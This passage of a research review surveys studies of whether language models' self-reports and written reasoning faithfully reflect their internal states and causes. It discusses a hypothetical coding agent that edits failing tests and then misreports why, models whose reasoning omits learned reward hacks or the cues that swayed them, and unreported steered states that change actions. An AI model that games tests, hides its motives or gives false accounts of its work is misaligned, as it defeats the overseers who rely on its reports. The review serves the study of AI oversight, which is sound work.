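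They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about some product. One character, Gregor Samsa, might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. If x₁ to x₅ are a machine's five attributes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its value to him is

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅,

where the p's are his random weights. Atkinson and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models to choose the option with the higher value, and never trained them to describe the weights. In a separate context, they asked each model to state the weights as numbers. They also estimated the weights the model was really using by fitting a statistical model to its choices. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the stated weights and the estimated ones.

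Random weights matter here because common sense can make a model's report look better informed than it is. All but the smallest model scored above chance before any training on preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the same common sense guided both the models' choices and their reports.

The ability to choose came well before the ability to report. In one model with 32 billion parameters, the choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83. Qwen3 models of several sizes all learned to choose well, but only the largest began to recover accurate reports. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative faithfulness. An overseer who questioned any of these models too early, or questioned one of the small ones, would have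 received confidently stated numbers that bore little relation to the model's behaviour.

The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. The model's reports became accurate as the preferences moved to earlier layers, perhaps because its existing mechanisms for putting information into words could then use them. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model made its reports much more faithful than training later layers as well did.

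Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence that the reports depend causally on the preferences. They estimated how much each trained component contributes to choosing and how much it contributes to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 across 32 models with accurate reports, and 0.08 across 32 matched models with inaccurate ones. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing whether a report is right, so it could eventually help them evaluate reports they can't otherwise check.

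These models report a stable fact stored in their weights about a fictional character's taste. Plunkett and colleagues note that such accurate answers may reflect stored self-knowledge, without the model monitoring its computation as it happens. The finding still supports an important class of self-report, since an overseer may want to know what dispositions training has given a model. It gives less reason to believe a model's account of what happened during a particular hour of work.

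Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their transient internal states. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One question was which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. In one of the models he discusses, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries, and anyone with access to the activations can check the answer. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions, and others about the probabilities they assigned to the next token, without losing other capabilities. He distinguishes this ability from introspection and compares it to the bodily sense of where one's limbs are. Training can evidently teach models to report some of their internal states, but this doesn't show that models can do so without that training.

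### Concept injection

Lindsey looked for a path from models' internal states to their reports that developers had not deliberately trained. In his method, concept injection, the researcher uses steering to make a known change inside the model that cannot be inferred from the text. The main experiment used several Claude models.

1. To build a vector for a word, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average of the activations for other words. He did this for 50 random words.
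2. A prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
3. On injection trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the trial began until the end of the reply. On control trials he added nothing.
4. Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before naming the concept.

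The last requirement keeps the model from noticing the injection by reading its own output. Steering can make a model write an out-of-place word, and the model may then infer that something has happened to it.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey recorded no false positives in 100 control trials for the production models. Weak injections usually led to a denial, and very strong ones led to garbled or obsessive text. Some denials still referred to the injected concept. For example, one reply after an injection of the "ocean" vector was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

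These rates imply that a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose that half the trials contain an injection and that the model says yes in 20% of those trials. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, a yes would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to 87%, while a no would lower it only to about 45%.

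Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept vector just makes the model more likely to say yes. The same vectors didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. He also considered whether the model claimed to detect a concept because doing so gave it a chance to mention that concept. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept even after denying a detection, Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. But the explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, he found signs of introspection in 2 of 50 replies.

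Even when a reply is successful, the experiment verifies only part of it. Models added that the thought felt "overly intense" or described emotional reactions to it, and the experiment can't show whether these details correspond to anything inside them.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the coding agent's case because it concerns what the model meant to write. He placed an unsuitable word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text, but it was still wrong about who wrote the word, since Lindsey had put it there both times.

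### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed an injection in any control trial (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). When a concept was injected, Qwen claimed an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Both models named the right concept far less often, in at most 13.9% of replies for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

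The wrong answers had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Wrong names tended to come about 12 words into the reply, earlier than right ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported an injection about as often as before, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it was. In their view, correct guesses happen because steering pushes the right word into the text. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation.

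Lederman and Mahowald's other controls make it less certain that models even detect an injection. When asked whether another model had received an injection, steered models said yes at many layers as often as when asked about themselves. At one setting, steered Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. This bias seems to be specific to prompts about strange experiences, so Lindsey's unrelated questions would have missed it. At some layers and strengths, models claimed to have received an injection more often than they made any of these false claims, and Lederman and Mahowald accept those cases as introspection. An earlier version of their paper interpreted the question about another model differently, and they now call that analysis incomplete.

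Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model that detects only something odd about a trial would score as well on Lindsey's task as one that detects changes to its activations, because the two always occur together. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, often labelled these new trials as injections. When the researchers offered a third answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can inject vectors into them.

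Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh's results suggest that when one of the models they tested answers yes, an overseer should conclude that something was unusual. An output that claims someone planted a thought goes further than those results support.

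### States that go unreported

In smaller models, the detection itself can disappear. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. He altered one component of a model while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question and then asked whether its computation had changed. A report had to beat three baselines:

- sham trials, in which he altered nothing;
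- random alterations that disrupted the output by a similar amount, so that a model would get no credit for noticing general damage;
- a copy of the model that saw only the visible text, which shows how much an outside reader could infer.

Ferrara scored the reports by the probability that a trial with a real alteration receives a higher detection score than a sham trial, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials. He acknowledges that he fully achieved the matched disruption for only one model and that his text-only observer was weak. Those shortcomings would matter more if the models had succeeded, because the two controls are meant to test whether a success has another explanation.

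The models' activations contained the missing information. In two of the models, a probe distinguished altered trials from sham ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report whether a trial had been altered, and it correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, using directions that weren't in its training data. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so an overseer who read only that answer would have missed that the model stated lower confidence when its computation had changed. Its confidence scored 0.647 on the same scale.

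Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, applied the method to a state with larger consequences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. They called it a pain direction, though the name doesn't establish that the models feel anything. Adding this direction changes the models' behavior. When Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness direction added.

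Without training to do so, the models did not reliably report the induced state. Ferrara added a pain direction to a model's activations while it did a neutral task, then asked what, if anything, had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Llama 3.1 8B named it in 4 of 120 trials at the highest dose under one wording, and in 3 of the same 120 when it saw only the text it had written while steered. Keeping the direction active during the question and answer raised the rate to at most 1.9%, at about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues had used. An adapter that removes a trained denial of having feelings did not change the result. Yet a probe on the activations just before the report separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and after training, two smaller models reported the state correctly on every held-out task.

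"Pain" may be a poor name for what the direction does. When Ferrara asked steered models to complete the words "I feel:", they wrote about guilt and worthlessness, and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model could therefore fail to choose "pain" from a list because the label didn't fit. But a poor label can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, without the adapter, answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

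For an overseer, this is the most worrying result of the group, because the unreported state changed the model's actions. Training models to report their states only partly solves the problem. When Ferrara trained models to report some states and tested them on others, the models reported that nothing was present for many of the new states.

### Ratings of happiness and interest

All of these experiments impose a state on the model from outside. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) examines states that arise in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi ran 40 ten-turn conversations between a small Llama model and a simulated user. After each turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with a probe for the same concept, built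 from the difference between the model's activations when it played, for example, a happy character and a sad one.

The numbers the model wrote were nearly useless. On average they took between 1.1 and 3.9 distinct values out of ten, depending on the concept, and they often stayed the same for many turns. Martorell and Bianchi therefore averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 6 a probability of 0.4 and 7 a probability of 0.6, they recorded 6.6. The rank correlation between these averages and the probe readings ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Steering the model along a concept's direction also moved its rating the expected way, which is evidence that the rating causally depends on that direction.

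The probe reading came from the turn before the rating question, so that the question couldn't affect it. The main control replaced each probe with a random direction, and the real probes did better. This shows that the ratings are related to something the probes measure, but not that the happiness rating measures happiness in particular, because a general positive tone in the model's activations could raise several ratings and probe readings together.

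Asking a model to rate its internal state may change that state. Ferrara cites Martorell and Bianchi's work as showing this effect and warns that it may apply to his own experiments. The rating would then partly describe a state that the question produced, making it weaker evidence of how happy the model's activations looked beforehand.

A rating could also track a state without giving the overseer new information. Martorell and Bianchi define introspection by covariation and causal dependence, and a rating can meet both criteria even if a reader could infer the same information from the conversation.

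### How detection works inside the model

Mechanistic studies may explain why a model can contain information about a change and still output a denial. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues describe a circuit whose default output is a denial. Some features of the activations respond to an injection by suppressing other features that would produce a "no". Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injections emerges from training on preferences between responses. Lindsey's results also suggest this, since models with only pretraining often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none did better than chance.

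Zou and colleagues studied the process in three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. They either injected a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt or injected nothing, and the model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They took the answer from the probabilities for the model's first output token, so the model could not infer it from text it had already written. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models identified the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection.

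These models are in the size range where Ferrara found nothing. The tasks differ, so small models may be able to report some internal changes despite Ferrara's result. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so their result doesn't show that small models would report a change when an overseer asks an ordinary question.

Attention heads move information between tokens, and Zou and colleagues found two groups of them that affect the answer. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. The researchers tested this by replacing a head's output in one run with its output from another. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads'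 outputs came from a run with an injection at a second, the model usually named the second. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model reported fewer positions, even if the router heads still carried the location.

A model can answer "none" even when the location of a change is available in its later layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of similar suppression in their much larger models. When the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials, and it fell again near the output. It is still unclear whether such gates also explain Ferrara's unreported pain states.

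There is some evidence about how models detect a vector injected into their activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes attention heads in fine-tuned models that attend more to an altered token when a strong injection pushes its activations in either direction. These heads respond to how far an activation is from its usual value, but not to which way it moved. This fits Lindsey's finding that, at a suitable strength, the reverse of a concept vector was about as noticeable as the vector itself, although the names the model then gave followed no pattern. The size of the change isn't the whole explanation, because Zou's models couldn't locate injections of random vectors of the same length. Models seem to detect injections best along directions they already use, even though their reports contain little about the concept.

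### Which self-reports have support

The best-supported self-reports concern dispositions. A model can have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, and a large enough model can describe preferences it learned in training, at least after enough of that training. Overseers can check both kinds of report against the model's behaviour. Reports of temporary states have support when developers train a model on those states and can verify the answers.

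Some large models can sometimes report that something unusual has happened inside them without being trained to do so. A model's denial is only weak evidence that nothing unusual happened, and its explanation of the cause is less credible than its report that something happened. Models' ratings of their own emotive states depend on their activations, but the comparison with random directions doesn't establish whether a rating reflects the particular emotion being rated.

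None of this gives the developer much reason to believe the coding agent when it writes that it left the tests alone "because you asked me to". To test such a statement, researchers would need agents whose motives they knew independently, as Atkinson and colleagues knew the preferences they had given Gregor Samsa. They could then check whether agents that behave identically for different reasons give different explanations, and whether those explanations are more accurate than the guesses of someone who had read the same prompt and code.

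## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Researchers can know one cause of a model's answer without looking inside the model if they put that cause in the prompt themselves. Most experiments on the chain of thought do this. A chain of thought ought to be better evidence than an explanation the developer asks for afterwards, because it is in context when the model answers, so it could affect the answer.

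Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that serves as rationalisation. A model that multiplies two long numbers probably needs the partial products it writes down, so they are part of how it reached the total. In a rationalisation, the model argues for an answer that something else has already determined. For example, if training has left a coding agent with a habit of editing tests that fail, the agent could write a page in favour of editing them without that page affecting what it does.

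*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. The reasoning is sufficient if it contains the information that determines the answer, and necessary if the model uses it to reach the answer. A good rationalisation is sufficient but not necessary, because it supports an answer the model would have given anyway. An overseer who checks that the conclusion follows from the reasoning has therefore tested only for sufficiency.

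### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Pick a different option at random, say A, and ask again with a cue that points to it. The cue may be a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata that lists A as the answer, or a black square beside option A.
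3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to A.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. The share that does is the faithfulness rate.

The third step assumes that the cue caused the switch. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so some switches to A may happen by chance, and in those cases there is no influence to mention. If 20 of 100 switches happened by chance and the reasoning mentioned the cue in 40 of the other 80, the test would give a rate of 40% when the true rate was 50%.

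Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They cued an answer by planting a positional pattern in the worked examples or by attributing the answer to an authority. On difficult reasoning tasks, the models' answers shifted towards the cued answer, but none of their explanations mentioned the cue. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the simple view that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The cue must have affected the answers in some way other than through the stated reasoning.

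Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, edited the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. An answer that stays the same after the reasoning is cut short or corrupted probably didn't depend on it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a great deal between tasks, and also with model size. Among models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion depended on its reasoning most. A capable model may ignore its reasoning on an easy question because it can answer without it, in which case the measure partly reflects ability. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this possibility and examines whether the pattern extends to other models.

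The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They put six kinds of cue into questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites their finding that when a cue had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgment rates modestly, then they plateaued.

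Chen and colleagues' result on reward hacking matters most for coding agents. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit the cues for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Coding environments can reward shortcuts similarly, so a developer whose agent learned to cheat during training shouldn't count on its reasoning to mention the cheating.

These models were from early 2025, and how often a model acknowledges a cue varies widely between models. Young tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of cue and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of cue, and was lowest, at 35.5%, for cues that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1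 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it something to discuss, while a helpful hint just makes the problem easier.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) suggests a reason why reasoning models mention cues more often than older chat models. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning steps. They trained conventional chat models with rewards for the whole output, including the reasoning, and people may prefer a tidy argument to one full of doubts and reversals.

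### From the reasoning to the final answer

Customers who can't see the raw reasoning need the cue's influence to appear in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where the 12 open models had chosen the wrong option that the cue recommended.

| | Answer contains a cue word | Answer contains none |
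|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contains a cue word | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning contains none | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have missed the cue in about 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% for someone reading only the reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93.0% of the chains of thought contained a cue word, but none of the 819 answers did. When Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in their reasoning, they usually acknowledged it in the answer too.

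In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets a similar gap as systematic suppression, but the counts don't establish that. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in long reasoning for other reasons. An answer to a multiple-choice question may also be so short that it contains only the choice and a line of justification. Young also counted every answer that matched the cue's wrong option, including any the model would have chosen without the cue. The table is better evidence of where an overseer should look than of why the models left out the cue.

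### Cues that arrive through tools

All of these experiments put the cue in the user's message. But an agent gets much of its information from the files, emails and web pages that its tools return, and a preference buried in one of them could also influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the prompt contains evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. In half the versions the text stated the preference outright, and in the others the model had to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

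Gema and colleagues counted reasoning as disclosing a cue's influence only if it included a stated intention to tailor the answer. An ordinary hint test requires only a mention of the cue, so reasoning would pass if it contained a passing remark that the user seems conservative, followed by a long argument for the conservative side, with no recorded decision to suit the user. To reduce the number of answers the model would have given anyway, they used only scenarios on which it took no firm position without the cue.

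All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop for cues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low disclosure rate is a bigger problem if the model often follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without saying so,

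U = F(1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those whose reasoning discloses the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, U is 0.2. U was higher for tool results in every model, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. OLMo shows why both measures are useful. It almost never disclosed cues from tools, but it seldom followed them either.

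The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models hadn't chosen to look anything up. They also relied on one language model to judge the reasoning. A second judge produced the same main pattern but higher disclosure rates for every model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between locations in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted cues in the user's message more often, which a developer who tracked only the gap would have mistaken for an improvement.

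### Answers that come before the reasoning

Hint experiments compare the written reasoning with a cause that the researcher supplied, while activations let researchers compare it with the model's own progress towards an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They took each chain of thought up to some point and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: they used a probe to read the activations, they interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately (forced answering), and they had another language model read the text so far and name the answer it had reached, if any. When the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer long before the language model reading the text can, the text is lagging behind what the model could already answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

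On MMLU, where many questions need little more than recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On the hardest GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the reader's does. A value near zero means the two rise at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader still lagged somewhat behind the probe on hard questions.

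In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning started. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then changed when the reasoning reached the difference between the versions. Someone reading that chain of thought would have seen the correction at about the time it happened.

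An overseer therefore has reason to look for phrases that signal a change of mind. Reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared in 4.5% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in ordinary MMLU responses, and in 2.0% of its steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout. By the reasoning used earlier for the agent's denials, one such step is modest evidence of real uncertainty, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.25. These counts support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which is that such phrases occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The researchers also found no consistent relation between when a reversal was written and when the probe's reading changed.

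Even accurate early predictions of a model's final answer don't show that the answer was already fixed. A probe can find information that the model isn't using, and forced answering shows the answer the model would give if interrupted, which later reasoning could still change. On MMLU, though, later reasoning rarely changed the answer on average. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

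Choices about actions may also form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool or reply directly. A probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted the choice with a score above 0.90 on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still have changed some choices.

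The prompt itself may explain part of that success, because when none of the available tools fits the request, the probe might be detecting the mismatch rather than a decision the model has made. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested for causation by steering models along the direction that separated tool calls from direct replies. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was toward or away from a tool call. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

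When steering reversed the model's choice, the model often gave reasons for the new choice in its chain of thought. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it couldn't play music and said so. With steering, it noticed the same mismatch, wrote that the user might want the song, and concluded that it should set the volume to 100. The steering was a cause of this action, but a reader couldn't have known that from the text.

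The experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues is good evidence that a model can write a rationalisation, but weaker evidence that its ordinary reasoning is one. They kept adding the direction while the model wrote, so the direction could have shaped the argument and the action together. The experiment doesn't show that the model would have acted on a choice fixed beforehand regardless of what it wrote.

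### What an omitted cue proves

The hint results have encouraged the strong conclusion that written reasoning doesn't explain a model's answers at all. Barez and colleagues (2025) had reason to press this point in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, since they estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable.

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test can't support that conclusion. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any account of it in sentences must leave things out. An account that omits the professor may be incomplete and still describe other steps that contributed to the answer. They ran the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the cue in at least 80% of switched answers, and then applied other tests to those failures. One test replaced the reasoning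 with three dots to check whether the answer depended on it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

They also asked how much of a cue's effect passes through the reasoning. Let x be the plain question and c the model's reasoning about it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with the cue and the reasoning it produces. With p as the probability of the option the cue recommends,

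direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, researchers give the model the question without the cue, along with reasoning it wrote when the cue was present. If this reasoning raises the probability of the recommended option from its normal 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although none of the reasoning mentioned the professor. The metadata cue, which gives the answer away, mostly affected the answer directly, rather than through the written reasoning.

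This result complicates the contrast between computation and rationalisation, since text can help cause an answer and still conceal why the model argued for it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for A, and the case then leads it to choose A, an overseer who reads the case won't learn about the professor. The measure may also overstate the reasoning's influence, because a chain of thought often states its conclusion, and a model that merely copied the letter would also show an indirect effect.

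Zaman and Srivastava's other argument for incompleteness is less convincing. They drew many samples for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the cue. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor cue, that chance was nearly 90% at 16 samples. But if each chain of thought independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be 89%, and an overseer normally reads only one. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square cues, and Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that the measure separates incompleteness from real unfaithfulness. However, a very low chance of mention per sample would produce much the same result, since 0.5% per sample gives only 8% over 16.

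METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more practical reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, not a narrative. A model has little reason to write down what it can work out at once, but when a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the work has to appear there in some form. If so, a model's failure to mention an easy hint would be weak evidence of whether it could leave out a complicated plan.

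To test this, METR measured how hard each clue was by asking the model to solve it immediately, with no written reasoning, and recording the probability the model gave to the right solution. METR classed a clue as trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. The professor, metadata and grading-code clues from Anthropic's original set-up were trivial for every model METR tested. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a software change note gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

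METR also guarded against accidental switches by using mathematics problems with whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice questions, and by keeping only the problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. A correct answer was therefore very likely to have come from the clue.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR says it may have mislabelled those three. The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought is faithful if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out. Under the strict definition, which requires an acknowledgement, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

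METR illustrates the difference with a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then write out 16 plus 7 and answer 23. This passes the relaxed test because all the arithmetic is there. An overseer could see how the model calculated 23 but would have a false explanation of why it did that calculation.

### How far the reply reaches

Boppana and colleagues' results fit METR's argument well. DeepSeek-R1's text lagged behind its activations on questions it could answer from memory, but not on questions it had to work out. Smaller versions of the model, for which MMLU is harder, also showed less lag in the first half of their reasoning.

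Gema and colleagues' results look like a counterexample, since models disclosed a preference less often when they had to infer it than when the text stated it. Their finding is compatible with METR's if a large model can recognise a political leaning from a few emails without writing anything down, but they didn't measure whether it can. They also required the reasoning to state a decision, which is closer to METR's strict definition. Still, their experiment indicates that METR's argument leaves out many influences, because a preference can tilt a judgement without giving the model anything to calculate.

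Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often than they usually would.

The value of the coding agent's reasoning depends on how much thought the misconduct takes. Changing an expected value in a test file takes one simple decision and a small edit, so an agent could do it without explaining its motive. That fits the rate of under 2% for learned reward hacks, and METR's argument doesn't help the developer in such cases, because the reasoning omits the fact the developer needed. An agent that had to plan changes across several files so that a reviewer wouldn't notice would probably need to write some of the plan down. METR thinks that many dangerous kinds of reasoning, such as planning covert sabotage, are complicated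 enough that models benefit from writing them out. That is a reasonable guess about current models, but it depends on how much they can do without writing, which can change from one generation to the next.

### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

The tests give different results partly because they measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups them into contextual tests, which change the model's input, parametric tests, which change its weights, and mechanistic tests. Replacing the reasoning with dots is a contextual test. Zaman and Srivastava used a parametric test, in which researchers make the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and then check whether its answer changes when it writes no reasoning. If the answer changes, the step probably described something that the model's weights contribute to the answer.

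The conditions of these two tests almost guarantee different results. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. In roughly those cases, replacing the reasoning with dots also leaves the answer unchanged, so the dots test would classify the reasoning as unfaithful. A chain of thought can match what the model knows without contributing to the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that the two kinds of faithfulness are separate and involve trade-offs, and concludes that no single score can represent both.

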